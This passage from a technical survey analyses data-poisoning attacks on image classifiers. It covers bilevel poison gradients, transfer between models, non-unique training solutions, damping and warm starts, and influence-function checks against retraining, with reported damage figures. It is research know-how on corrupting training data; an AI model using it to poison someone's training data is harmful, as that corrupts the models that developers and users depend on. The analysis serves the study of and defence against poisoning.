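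None of the MNIST losses in the table exceeds the 3% budget. The losses on CIFAR-10 were larger. With 3% poison, TGDA lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 4.29 points and that of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, by 5.54 points. MetaPoison, a method designed for targeted attacks, lowered them by 1.13 and 2.05 points. For the attack on ResNet-18, Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and attacked each separately, which took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. These losses are much smaller than the 14 points that Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2025.

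### Poisons made on one model and used on another

If a poison works only on the model used to compute it, the attacker has to know the victim's architecture. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested whether poison transfers between models on the spam and ransomware tasks. Poison made for one linear classifier worked about as well on the other, and did less but still noticeable damage to the ten-neuron network. Poison made for the network had much less effect on the linear models.

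On the three-digit task, poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network. Poison made for the network harmed logistic regression no more than random label flips did, which is unsurprising because the optimization had changed the images so little.

The 2022 results are different. In the table below, each row is the model for which Lu and colleagues computed TGDA poison, and each column is a model trained on that poison. Each cell gives the accuracy the trained model lost, in percentage points.

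| Poison made for | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison made for logistic regression still has little effect on networks, but poison made for the convolutional network damages all three models. It harms logistic regression more than the poison made for that model does. The attack on logistic regression therefore failed to find a more damaging poison, which can happen even when the victim's training problem is convex.

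The last row also shows how well the models resist the same poisoned images. The convolutional network's error rose by the fewest percentage points, from 0.87% to 1.98%, but it more than doubled. Logistic regression's error rose by about two-fifths, from 7.65% to 10.87%. Whether networks look harder to poison therefore depends partly on whether one measures the absolute or the relative increase in error.

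### Small budgets

The 2017 attack on a convolutional network used only ten poisoned images, about 1% of the training data. Müller and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers on 300 images of the same three digits, with 10% back-gradient poison, and its accuracy was 86%. They then used a defence that trains a model, discards examples with labels to which the model assigns very low probability, and trains again. Accuracy rose to 95%, so the poison had probably lowered it by about nine points.

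This suggests that the weak 2017 result does not carry over to larger budgets and smaller training sets, but it does not show that the poison gradient works well on convolutional networks. For the ten-neuron network on the same digits, random label flips lowered accuracy just as much as the optimized poison. Convolutional networks were still somewhat more robust overall. Across the four image datasets on which Müller and colleagues tested both types of network, accuracy under attack averaged 94% for the convolutional network and 90% for the ten-neuron one.

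Label flips do harm mainly when data are scarce. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images to the full MNIST dataset as there were clean ones, the convolutional network lost only 0.07 points of accuracy. A larger budget helps the attacker much more if the poison is well chosen, but even the damage from TGDA grew much more slowly than the budget once the share of poison was large.

### Shortened training runs

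An attacker who stops the simulated training early optimizes against a model the victim will never use. Three steps gave nearly the right gradient in the ridge example, but there is no such guarantee for a network.

The experiments with TGDA give some idea of how much the simulated training matters. When Lu and colleagues did not train the simulated victim on the poison, the three-layer network lost only 0.02 points. It lost 1.01 points with one training step per attacker step, and 1.50 with 20. The strongest attack instead used 20 attacker steps per training step. With that attack, the network lost 1.71 points, but the computation took ten times as much as the default.

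Lu and colleagues normally let the simulated victim continue training from its current weights after each change to the poison. They also tried resetting it to the same clean weights after each change, so that it never trained on the poison for more than 20 steps. With these resets, the damage to the convolutional network fell from 1.11 to 0.80 points.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues removed the mismatch between the two runs. They differentiated through 700 or 800 steps, as many as the victim would take, and used new random initial weights for every update of the poison so that it would not depend on one starting point. Their networks had two hidden layers and between about 25,000 and 200,000 parameters. Each task was to separate two classes, such as the digits 0 and 8 or aeroplanes and frogs, with 5,000 training images.

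The attack significantly raised the error of networks trained without a penalty on the size of the weights. The rise was only moderate when the developer tuned the penalty on a small set of trusted data. This shows that a fairly long derivative chain is workable for a small network. However, the attacker could replace up to 35% of the training images, and all the replacements started with flipped labels. The experiments compare different penalties but do not compare optimized poison with plain label flips, so they do not isolate the benefit of the longer run. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also warn that more steps make the gradient more accurate but can make the poison overfit the attacker's validation set.

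### Larger training sets

Most of the early attacks used very small training sets. Biggio and colleagues trained their support vector machines on 100 images, and the network experiments of 2017 used between 100 and 1,000 examples. To test whether size mattered, Lu and colleagues ran the 2012 support vector machine attack and the back-gradient attack on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, varying the size of the training set but keeping the poison at 3%. Both attacks became less effective as the training set grew.

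A support vector machine has a convex training problem at every size, so nonconvexity cannot explain why it resists poison better as the dataset grows. A fixed share of poison also does not have to lose its effect in a larger dataset. If 3% of a set of numbers have the same extreme value, they shift the mean by the same amount whether the set contains 100 numbers or 10,000. A likely reason for the growing resistance is that a small training set leaves much of the model undetermined. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 100 images cannot fix the weights of a linear classifier in every direction. In the remaining directions, only the penalty on the weights limits the poison's effect. A larger clean dataset leaves the attacker fewer such directions.

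Small training sets also make attacks look less computationally demanding than they are, because poisoning 3% of 100 images means optimizing only three. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Hammer and the Nut* that bilevel attacks need a lot of computation even against linear classifiers, since they retrain the model many times. They instead placed wrongly labelled points where the examples of another class were most densely packed, which required no training. On MNIST, with 400 training images, this did about as much damage to linear classifiers as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more. The success of bilevel attacks on small convex problems is therefore weaker evidence that the poison gradient is useful than it first appears.

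However, all three models in the 2022 benchmark trained on the same data, so the size of the training set cannot explain the differences between them. Logistic regression lost 28 times as many percentage points of accuracy as the convolutional network with back-gradient poison, but only 2.5 times as many with TGDA.

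## Many solutions to one training problem

The implicit formula treats the trained parameters as a function of the training data alone. But a network's final weights also depend on the random seed and the length of training, so an attacker can't predict from the data alone how the trained network will respond to a change in one poisoned image.

### Separate basins and flat valleys

A training problem can have many solutions for two reasons, which affect the poison gradient differently.

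A nonconvex loss can have several separate basins, each with its own lowest point. Suppose training minimizes $(w^2 - x)^2/4$, where $x$ is a number the attacker controls. At $x = 1$ the minima are $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, and gradient descent with small steps ends at whichever has the same sign as the starting weight. The second derivative in $w$ is 2 at both minima, so the implicit formula applies and correctly gives $dw^*/dx = 1/2$ at the first and $-1/2$ at the second. The attacker can compute the derivative in either basin but does not know which one the victim's training will reach.

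A loss can also be flat along a whole curve or surface of equally good solutions, usually because the model has more parameters than the data determine. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) note in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that a model with more parameters than data points typically has infinitely many solutions with the lowest possible loss. Along such a curve or surface, the Hessian is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. This happens even in linear regression, which has a convex loss, if there are more weights than training examples.

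Some losses have both features. In the model that predicts $a \times b$ when the right answer is 6, the solutions form two curved valleys, one with both parameters positive and one with both negative. Adding a small penalty on $a^2 + b^2$ leaves only two isolated minima, near (2.45, 2.45) and (−2.45, −2.45). The Hessian is invertible at each minimum, but the curvature along the old valley is small because it is proportional to the penalty's weight.

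### Two weights and one training point

The smallest example of a flat valley is a linear model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its only training point is (1, 1), with label 1, and the attacker cares about the prediction at the test input (1, 0), which is simply $w_1$. The training loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$$

Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is a solution. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5). A run that starts at (1, 0) already has zero loss and stays there.

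Now the attacker shifts the training point to $(1 + d,\, 1)$. Gradient descent changes the weights in the ratio $1 + d$ to 1, until the model fits the new point. The test prediction at the end of each run is

$$\frac{1+d}{(1+d)^2+1} \;\text{ from } (0,0), \qquad 1 - \frac{d(1+d)}{(1+d)^2+1} \;\text{ from } (1,0)$$

At $d = 0$, the first expression changes at rate 0 and the second at rate $-1/2$. Raising $d$ to 0.1 moves the first prediction only from 0.5 to 0.498, but lowers the second from 1 to 0.950. An attacker who wants a lower prediction should increase $d$ in the second case, but has no gradient to follow in the first. The data and the loss are the same in both cases, and both runs have converged fully. The loss is convex, so separate basins cannot explain the difference.

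The implicit formula cannot distinguish the two runs' rates from many others. The Hessian is

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

and the linear system for the change in the weights reduces to one equation with two unknowns:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dd} + \frac{dw_2}{dd} = -w_1$$

The correct derivatives are $(0, -1/2)$ for the first run and $(-1/2, -1/2)$ for the second. Both satisfy the equation, but so do infinitely many other vectors. The method that needs less computation solves $Hv = \nabla_w L(D_{val}, w^*)$ for one vector $v$. If the attacker's objective is the test prediction, this equation has no solution, because the objective's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and $Hv$ always has two equal entries.

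### What damping computes

The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, replacing $H^{-1}$ with $(H + \epsilon I)^{-1}$. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the inverse then multiplies by $1/(\lambda + \epsilon)$ instead of $1/\lambda$. This makes little difference in directions of high curvature and keeps the result finite in flat ones.

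In the two-weight example, the damped formula gives a rate of $-w_1/(2 + \epsilon)$ for the test prediction. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this rate approaches the one given by the *pseudoinverse*, which produces the smallest solution to the linear system.

| Start of training | End of training | Test prediction | True rate | Damped formula, small $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
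| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The damped formula is correct for the second run but not the first. Vicol and colleagues explain that it is the exact derivative for a changed training problem, which adds a penalty of $\frac{\epsilon}{2}\lVert w - w'\rVert^2$ to the victim's loss for moving away from the solution $w'$ that training has already reached. This describes a victim who starts from $w'$ and moves no further than the new data require. The first run instead starts again from (0, 0) after the data change, so it ends at a different place along the valley.

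If the victim instead adds a penalty $\frac{\epsilon}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to its own training loss, the minimizer is unique and the test prediction changes at rate $\epsilon/(2+\epsilon)^2$. This rate tends to 0 as $\epsilon$ shrinks, which matches the run from (0, 0). The matrix to invert is again $H + \epsilon I$, but the limit is 0 instead of −0.25. The difference arises because the penalty leaves a training error of about $\epsilon/2$, and the inverse divides the effect of this error by $\epsilon$ in the flat direction. The error therefore still contributes 0.25 as the penalty shrinks to zero. An attacker who trains without a penalty and adds damping afterwards misses this contribution.

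Attackers can also introduce damping without meaning to. A common way to approximate the inverse Hessian is to sum the first $K$ terms of a series with step size $\alpha$. Vicol and colleagues point out that this acts much like damping with $\epsilon = 1/(\alpha K)$. With a step size of 0.1 and 20 terms, the implied damping is 0.5. Unrolling only a few training steps has a similar effect, because gradient descent makes little progress in directions of low curvature.

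### Optimistic and pessimistic attackers

Mathematicians have two standard conventions for bilevel problems with several inner solutions. In the *optimistic* version, the follower picks the solution that suits the leader best. In the *pessimistic* version, the follower picks the one that suits the leader worst. If $S(D_p)$ is the set of all minimizers of the training loss, these two versions of the poisoning problem are

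$$\max_{D_p}\,\max_{w \in S(D_p)} L(D_{val}, w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{D_p}\,\min_{w \in S(D_p)} L(D_{val}, w)$$

Either convention makes the problem well defined, but neither helps the attacker choose $d$ in the two-weight example. For every value of $d$ and every test prediction, some solution fits the training point and gives that prediction. The optimistic attacker therefore expects unlimited damage from every choice of $d$, and the pessimistic attacker expects none.

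The outer objective can also jump. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) gives an example in which the leader chooses $x$ to minimize $x^2 + y^2$, while the follower chooses $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimize $-xy$. The follower picks $y = 1$ if $x$ is positive and $y = 0$ if $x$ is negative, but every allowed $y$ is equally good if $x = 0$. On the optimistic reading, the leader's best choice is $x = 0$, which gives a value of 0. On the pessimistic reading, $x = 0$ gives a value of 1. Small negative values of $x$ bring the objective arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it, so the pessimistic problem has no solution. The follower's problem is linear, and therefore convex.

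Both conventions also assume implausible behavior from the victim. Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, object that the follower would have to choose a solution by its effect on the leader's objective, but in machine learning the follower normally has no access to the data that define this objective. A poisoning victim has never seen the attacker's validation set and would have no reason to pick the model that does worst on it.

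Some algorithms adopt the optimistic convention as a side effect of how they work. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (Mehra and Hamm, 2019) avoids the inverse Hessian by minimizing a single function of the data and the weights, which adds a penalty on the slope of the training loss to the outer objective. The method therefore adjusts the simulated victim's weights, as well as the data, partly to reduce the outer objective. On artificial problems with singular Hessians, it reached the correct solution, while unrolling and a damped implicit method did not. However, in at least one of these problems the correct solution was the optimistic one, because the pessimistic version has no finite answer, so the comparison favoured a method that assumes a cooperative follower.

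Mehra and Hamm's poisoning experiment used penalized logistic regression, which has only one solution. They repeated the 2017 test of Muñoz-González and colleagues on 1,000 MNIST images, where accuracy without poison was 87%. With 6% poison, accuracy fell to 67.6% with the penalty method and 66.9% with the implicit method. The back-gradient attack in the original paper left accuracy at 79%. The penalty and implicit methods are quite different algorithms, but they did almost equal damage when the training problem had only one solution. The 2017 learner was also strongly convex, so its weaker result probably reflects the older attack method.

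Nonconvex losses add another problem because both conventions refer to global minima. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) argues that assuming the follower has enough computing power to find them is unrealistic. Allowing local minima as well makes the problem easier to solve but changes its answer. No one can list all of a network's local minima, and there is no agreed rule for choosing a representative few.

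*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the outer objective of the optimistic problem is differentiable if the inner solutions form one smooth, connected, bounded surface and a single point on it is best for the leader. The gradient is then given by the implicit formula with the Hessian's pseudoinverse in place of its inverse. At the leader's best point, a small move along the surface does not change the outer objective to first order, so the part of the solution's derivative that the Hessian leaves undetermined does not affect the gradient. If two points tie for best, a small change in the data can switch which one is chosen, which can put a kink in the objective. Masiha and colleagues construct an example with infinitely many kinks in an arbitrarily small interval, even though both loss functions are smooth.

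Finding the best point on the solution surface takes a lot of computation. The algorithm from Masiha and colleagues draws $N$ candidate solutions, keeps the one that suits the leader best and differentiates there. One part of the bound on the squared selection error shrinks as $N^{-1/k}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the surface, so halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many candidates if $k = 10$. Masiha and colleagues say that some such dependence on $k$ is unavoidable in the worst case. A network with ten million parameters must meet at most 500,000 conditions to fit 50,000 images in ten classes exactly, which would leave a surface with millions of dimensions.

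They also tested a version that needed less computation, using it to choose the mixture of fine-tuning data for language models. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 92.58% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 4.18 points more than an earlier bilevel method. Each candidate received only one training step per round, so the experiment hardly explored the solution surface. A developer can reasonably be optimistic because they run the training and can keep whichever candidate does best, but a poisoner doesn't control the victim's training.

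### Making the training algorithm part of the problem

Arbel and Mairal propose to specify how the follower arrives at a solution. A *selection map* $\phi(x, y)$ takes the leader's choice $x$ and the follower's current parameters $y$, and returns one critical point of the inner loss. If $y$ is already a critical point, the map must return $y$. The natural example is the point that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches from $y$. Once the attacker knows the map and the starting point, the trained model is again a function of the data. In the two-weight example, 0 and −1/2 are both correct derivatives of the same selection map, from different starting points.

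The map does not always have a derivative. For example, the loss may form a circular valley around a central hill, where training can stop anywhere on the valley floor. If a small change in the data tilts this landscape, only one point of the valley remains lowest, and a run that used to stop on the opposite side now travels halfway round to reach it. Arbel and Mairal rule out such cases by requiring that the set of critical points keeps its shape as $x$ varies, and that the loss is flat only along this set. If the run also ends at a local minimum, the derivative exists under some further technical conditions.

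Calculating this derivative generally requires tracking the parameters' sensitivity to $x$ throughout training, as unrolling does. Arbel and Mairal show that the pseudoinverse formula is exact when the run starts at a local minimum. Otherwise, the true derivative can have an extra component along the valley. For the run from (0, 0) in the two-weight example, this component is $(1/4, -1/4)$, which accounts for the whole error in the test prediction's rate of change.

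Their version of the game concerns where training would go from the follower's current parameters. Once training has converged, any further run starts at a solution, which is why the pseudoinverse is the right tool. The same calculation would suit an attack on someone who fine-tunes a model that the attacker already has. But the usual poisoning victim trains from new random weights, like the run from (0, 0).

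### Cold and warm starts

After each change to the poison, an attacker who simulates the victim's training can either reset the simulated weights to their initial values and train again (a *cold start*) or continue training from the current weights (a *warm start*). A warm start takes much less computation.

When the inner problem has a unique solution, the choice between a warm and a cold start affects only the speed of the attack. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) studies training steps that bring any two parameter settings closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Small enough gradient steps on a smooth, strongly convex loss have this property. Every run then converges to the same point, wherever it starts. In their data poisoning experiment, Grazzi and colleagues found that a warm start can help, although their own cold-start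 method remained competitive.

When the loss has a flat valley, the choice between a cold start and a warm start affects the result. Suppose the attacker in the two-weight example moves the training point from (1, 1) to (2, 1). A cold start from (0, 0) ends at (0.4, 0.2), and a warm start from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (0.3, 0.4). Both models fit the new point exactly, but they predict 0.4 and 0.3 at the test input. If the attacker keeps switching between the two training points, the warm-started weights approach (0, 1), the only setting that fits both. The simulated model then still fits the point that is no longer in its training set. A victim who trains only on the final version of the data will not reproduce this.

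Vicol and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their main task was dataset distillation, whose outer problem is to find a tiny synthetic dataset that trains a model to do well on the original data. This is the same kind of bilevel problem as indiscriminate poisoning, with the opposite goal. In one test, the original data formed two concentric rings, one for each class, and the synthetic dataset had only one point per class. During a warm-started run, the two points moved along the boundary between the rings, and the network learned from every position they passed through. This network did nearly as well as one trained on the original data. Networks trained from scratch on the final two points, or on any earlier pair from the run, did poorly.

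They found the same pattern with images. The table shows accuracy on the original data, in percent, with one and with ten synthetic examples.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7 / 89.1 | 33.2 / 83.0 | 17.6 / 46.9 |
| Warm start | 90.8 / 97.5 | 88.2 / 94.2 | 50.3 / 59.8 |
| Warm start, then retraining | 12.9 / 17.1 | 7.0 / 12.6 | 10.2 / 8.9 |

The simulated model is much more accurate with a warm start than with a cold start, but it loses almost all of that accuracy when retrained. In another experiment, Vicol and colleagues tuned a network that altered a training set of only 50 images. On MNIST, warm-start accuracy was 93%, and retraining reduced it to 9%. Random guessing would give about 10%.

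Distillation is an extreme case, since one or ten examples leave almost the whole model undetermined. In a poisoning attack, clean data make up most of the training set and limit which weights training can reach. The attack by Lu and colleagues supports this distinction, since it used warm starts and its poison still harmed networks trained from scratch. Their test with resets does not isolate the effect of warm versus cold starts, because the resets also shortened the simulated training on the poison.

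The attacker's problem can also have many solutions, and errors in the gradient affect which one the attack finds. Vicol and colleagues chose the labels of 13 synthetic points so that a model trained on them would fit one original point. Many sets of labels achieved this. Accurate gradients led to small labels, while shorter series or heavier damping led to larger ones. The effect occurs even if the inner solution is unique. An attacker with millions of pixels to adjust may similarly find a poison that works but changes the images more than necessary.

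### When the choice of solution does not matter

Having many solutions is harmless if they all behave alike on the data the attacker cares about. Solla and Royset use a precise version of this condition in one of their convergence results. They require the best and worst inner solutions to give the same value of the outer objective, for the current data and all nearby data.

Two models can make identical test predictions before the attack and still have different poison gradients. Suppose the test input in the two-weight example is (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). Every solution then predicts 1. After the attacker shifts the training point to $(1+d,\, 1)$, the prediction becomes $1 - d\,w_1$. Its rate of change with respect to $d$ is about $-0.5$ for the run from (0, 0) and $-1$ for the run from (1, 0).

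The condition does hold when the extra solutions all represent the same function, as with networks that differ only in the order of their hidden neurons, or pairs with the same product in the $a \times b$ model. A network can therefore have a nonconvex loss, a singular Hessian and many minimizers without any ambiguity in the poison gradient.

El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, treating the inner problem as a search for a function instead of a set of weights. With squared error and unlimited data, the solution is a unique function that gives the average target at each input, though many settings of the weights may represent it. For limited data, they derive error bounds for two-layer networks in a regime where training is much like that of a linear model. In experiments outside this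 regime, the result depended on the initialization, and this dependence sometimes improved performance.

A training problem with a unique solution can still be hard to poison. Suppose a flexible model has learned the average label at every input, and an attacker adds wrongly labelled images that look just like the clean ones and make up 3% of the training set. The average moves only about 3% of the way towards the wrong label, which is too little to change most decisions. If the poisoned images look nothing like the clean ones, predictions on clean images do not change at all. The poison gradient is well defined in both cases, but the attacker gains little from following it. Real networks have limited data and must generalize from each training image to others, so poison can do more harm, but the training data is also less able to determine a single function.

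How much the existence of multiple training solutions matters depends on which inputs are attacked. Clean data constrain a network most tightly on test images that resemble many training images, and least on unusual ones. An indiscriminate attack averages the loss over thousands of test images, so differences between solutions may partly cancel. A targeted attack on one unusual image does no such averaging, so its gradient may depend heavily on which solution the victim's training reaches.

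## Influence functions tested against retraining, 2017 to 2021

An attacker can evaluate the implicit formula on any trained network, whether or not the formula's conditions hold, and then retrain the network to measure the error. Most such checks come from research on explaining models. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians used *influence functions* to estimate which data points a fitted regression depended on most, without refitting it. Their datasets were often tiny, with 24 data points and 10 parameters in one case. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique to neural networks and also used it to poison images.

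### Reweighting a training point

Let $\ell(z, w)$ be the loss on one training example $z$, let $R(w)$ be the average loss over all $n$ examples, and let $H$ be the Hessian of $R$. Suppose the developer gives $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes $R(w) + \epsilon\,\ell(z, w)$. The slope at the new minimum $w_\epsilon$ is zero:

$$\nabla R(w_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, w_\epsilon) = 0$$

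Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{dw_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z, w^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, w^*)$$

Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example $z_{test}$ then changes by approximately

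$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(z_{test}, w^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, w^*)$$

The gradient on the right is the pull of $z$ on the parameters, which is large if the model fits $z$ badly. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is largest in directions where moving them barely raises the loss on the other examples. The gradient on the left converts the parameter change into a change in the test loss.

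For the mean of 100 numbers, the formula predicts that removing $x$ will move the mean by $(w^* - x)/100$. The true shift is $(w^* - x)/99$, so the estimate is off by 1%. The error is larger if the removed point contributes much of the curvature. In the ridge regression example, with clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and a poisoned point (1, −1), the formula predicts that removing the poison will raise the weight by 0.22, and refitting raises it by 0.26. If the poisoned input is 3 instead of 1, the formula predicts an increase of 0.28, and refitting gives 0.70. The formula uses the Hessian with the poison included, which is 15, but the Hessian without the poison is 6. The loss is strongly convex throughout, so the whole error comes from the size of the change.

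### Altering a training point

To replace an example $z$ with an altered version $z'$, the attacker moves the weight $1/n$ from one to the other. The parameters change by approximately

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\big(\nabla \ell(z', w^*) - \nabla \ell(z, w^*)\big)$$

This version does not require the altered example to resemble the original, so it also covers changes an attacker cannot make gradually, such as swapping a word or a label. Koh and Liang did not test it on such changes. It still requires the example to carry little weight in training. In the ridge example, moving the poisoned input from 1 to 3 in one step gives a predicted weight of −0.37, while refitting gives 0.13.

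For a small change to the pixels $x$ of a training image, the difference between the two gradients is approximately the change multiplied by the derivative of $\nabla_w \ell$ with respect to $x$. The slope of the test loss with respect to the pixels is then

$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\partial\,\nabla_w \ell(z, w^*)}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_{test}, w^*)$$

This is the poison gradient from the implicit formula, derived differently. Koh and Liang say their attack is mathematically equivalent to those of Biggio and colleagues and of Mei and Zhu.

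The attacker repeats the usual steps of computing the gradient, adjusting the image and retraining, but starts from a clean training image and keeps its correct label. Each adjustment moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of $s$. An indiscriminate attack uses the average loss over many test examples instead of the loss on one, as in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), which attacks linear classifiers.

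### Approximating the inverse Hessian

Both formulas need the vector $H^{-1}u$, where $u$ is the gradient of the test loss. Conjugate gradients can supply it, but every iteration passes through the whole training set. For large datasets, Koh and Liang used a method from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*. It starts from $v_0 = u$ and repeats

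$$v_j = u + (I - H)\,v_{j-1}$$

With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and $u = 1$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. With a curvature of 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but the value is only about 64 after 100 steps and takes about 500 steps to pass 99. With a curvature of 3, the values alternate between positive and negative and keep growing in size, so the attacker must first scale the loss down until no curvature exceeds 1. With a negative curvature, the values grow without limit, and the attacker has to add damping.

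The method saves time by using the Hessian of one randomly chosen example, or a small batch, at each step. A step then takes about as long as computing that example's gradient. Averaging several repetitions reduces the random error. Agarwal and colleagues developed the method for strongly convex losses, and their guarantee requires at least $2\kappa \ln(4\kappa)$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the largest curvature of any single example's loss divided by the smallest curvature of the average loss. If $\kappa$ is 1,000, that is about 16,600 steps.

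On logistic regression with 55,000 MNIST images, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten repetitions of 5,000 steps, which sample fewer examples in total than one pass through the data. Neural networks are harder, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reports that the method often needs thousands of iterations. Zhu and Cangelosi prefer a newer technique, EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices and needs no iteration.

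### The first retraining tests

Koh and Liang picked a misclassified MNIST digit and estimated the influence of every training image on its loss. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 most influential images in turn. For logistic regression, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a support vector machine, the formula greatly overestimated the changes, because the second derivative of the hinge loss does not reflect how close a point is to the kink. When they used a smooth approximation of the hinge in the calculation, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95.

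Koh and Liang (2017) also tested a convolutional network. Because they had to retrain it many times, they used only 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the MNIST training set. After 500,000 steps the network had still not converged, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping. Across the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss from removing each image had a correlation of 0.86.

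"Retraining" the network meant removing an image and continuing from the trained weights for another 30,000 steps. The network probably stayed close to its earlier solution, which is the situation the damped formula describes, so the test is weak evidence about a victim who trains from new random weights.

### Poisoned images on a frozen network

For their attack, Koh and Liang used Inception v3, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. They froze every layer except the last and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 images of each. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They then tried to make it misclassify each of those 591 images by altering training images so slightly that their stored 8-bit pixel values stayed the same.

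Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the model's prediction for 335 of the 591 targets, or 57%. Altering two images flipped the prediction for 77% of targets, and altering ten flipped it for all but one. Koh and Liang attacked each target separately, with its own altered training set. In another test, they altered a single training image to raise the average loss on 30 photographs of one dog, which flipped 16 of the 30 predictions.

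Although the network is deep, the training problem in this attack is convex. The frozen layers convert each image into a list of features, and the victim trains only the last layer on those features, which is logistic regression. The attacker differentiates through the frozen layers to compute how changes to the pixels affect the features. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can compute useful poison gradients through a deep network, but it does not show that this works when the victim also trains the earlier layers.

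The frozen layers also help the attacker. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in features. The training set was also small for the number of features. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, which uses the same dataset, lists 2,048 features per image and notes that an attacker may be able to exploit overfitting. Koh and Liang found that the attack pushed the model to overfit in directions where the training data varied little, and they expected the attack to become harder with more training images.

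### Larger networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran retraining tests on a much wider range of networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. The networks were small enough to compute and invert the Hessian exactly, which separates errors in the formula from errors in approximating the inverse. They trained each network for 60,000 full-batch steps, removed influential examples one at a time, and continued training for 7,500 steps. Their main measure was the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they match.

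*Weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, made the largest difference. For a network with one hidden layer of five neurons, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Weight decay adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so Basu and colleagues had to add damping of 0.001, which multiplies any gradient component along a flat direction by 1,000. The predicted weight changes then differed greatly from those that retraining produced.

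The correlation between influence estimates and retraining results fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 to 50 neurons. A wider network has more parameters for the same data, so its loss is nearly flat in more directions, and the inverse Hessian magnifies small errors in those directions.

Depth also reduced the correlation between influence estimates and retraining results, especially beyond five layers. Basu and colleagues link this to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which rose with depth. The influence formula accounts for high curvature by inverting the Hessian, but it uses only the curvature at the trained weights, so the estimate becomes inaccurate if the curvature changes as the weights move. Stronger weight decay reduced the curvature of a deep network and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

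On Iris, replacing the exact inverse Hessian with the iterative method lowered the correlations only slightly, though more for deeper networks. Most of the error on Iris must come from the first-order formula itself, so a better way of inverting the Hessian would not remove it.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Basu and colleagues tested networks ranging from Koh and Liang's, with 2,600 parameters, to ResNet-50, with about 25 million. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss, then retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results. The last column for each dataset shows the highest-loss image when the network was trained without weight decay.

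| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
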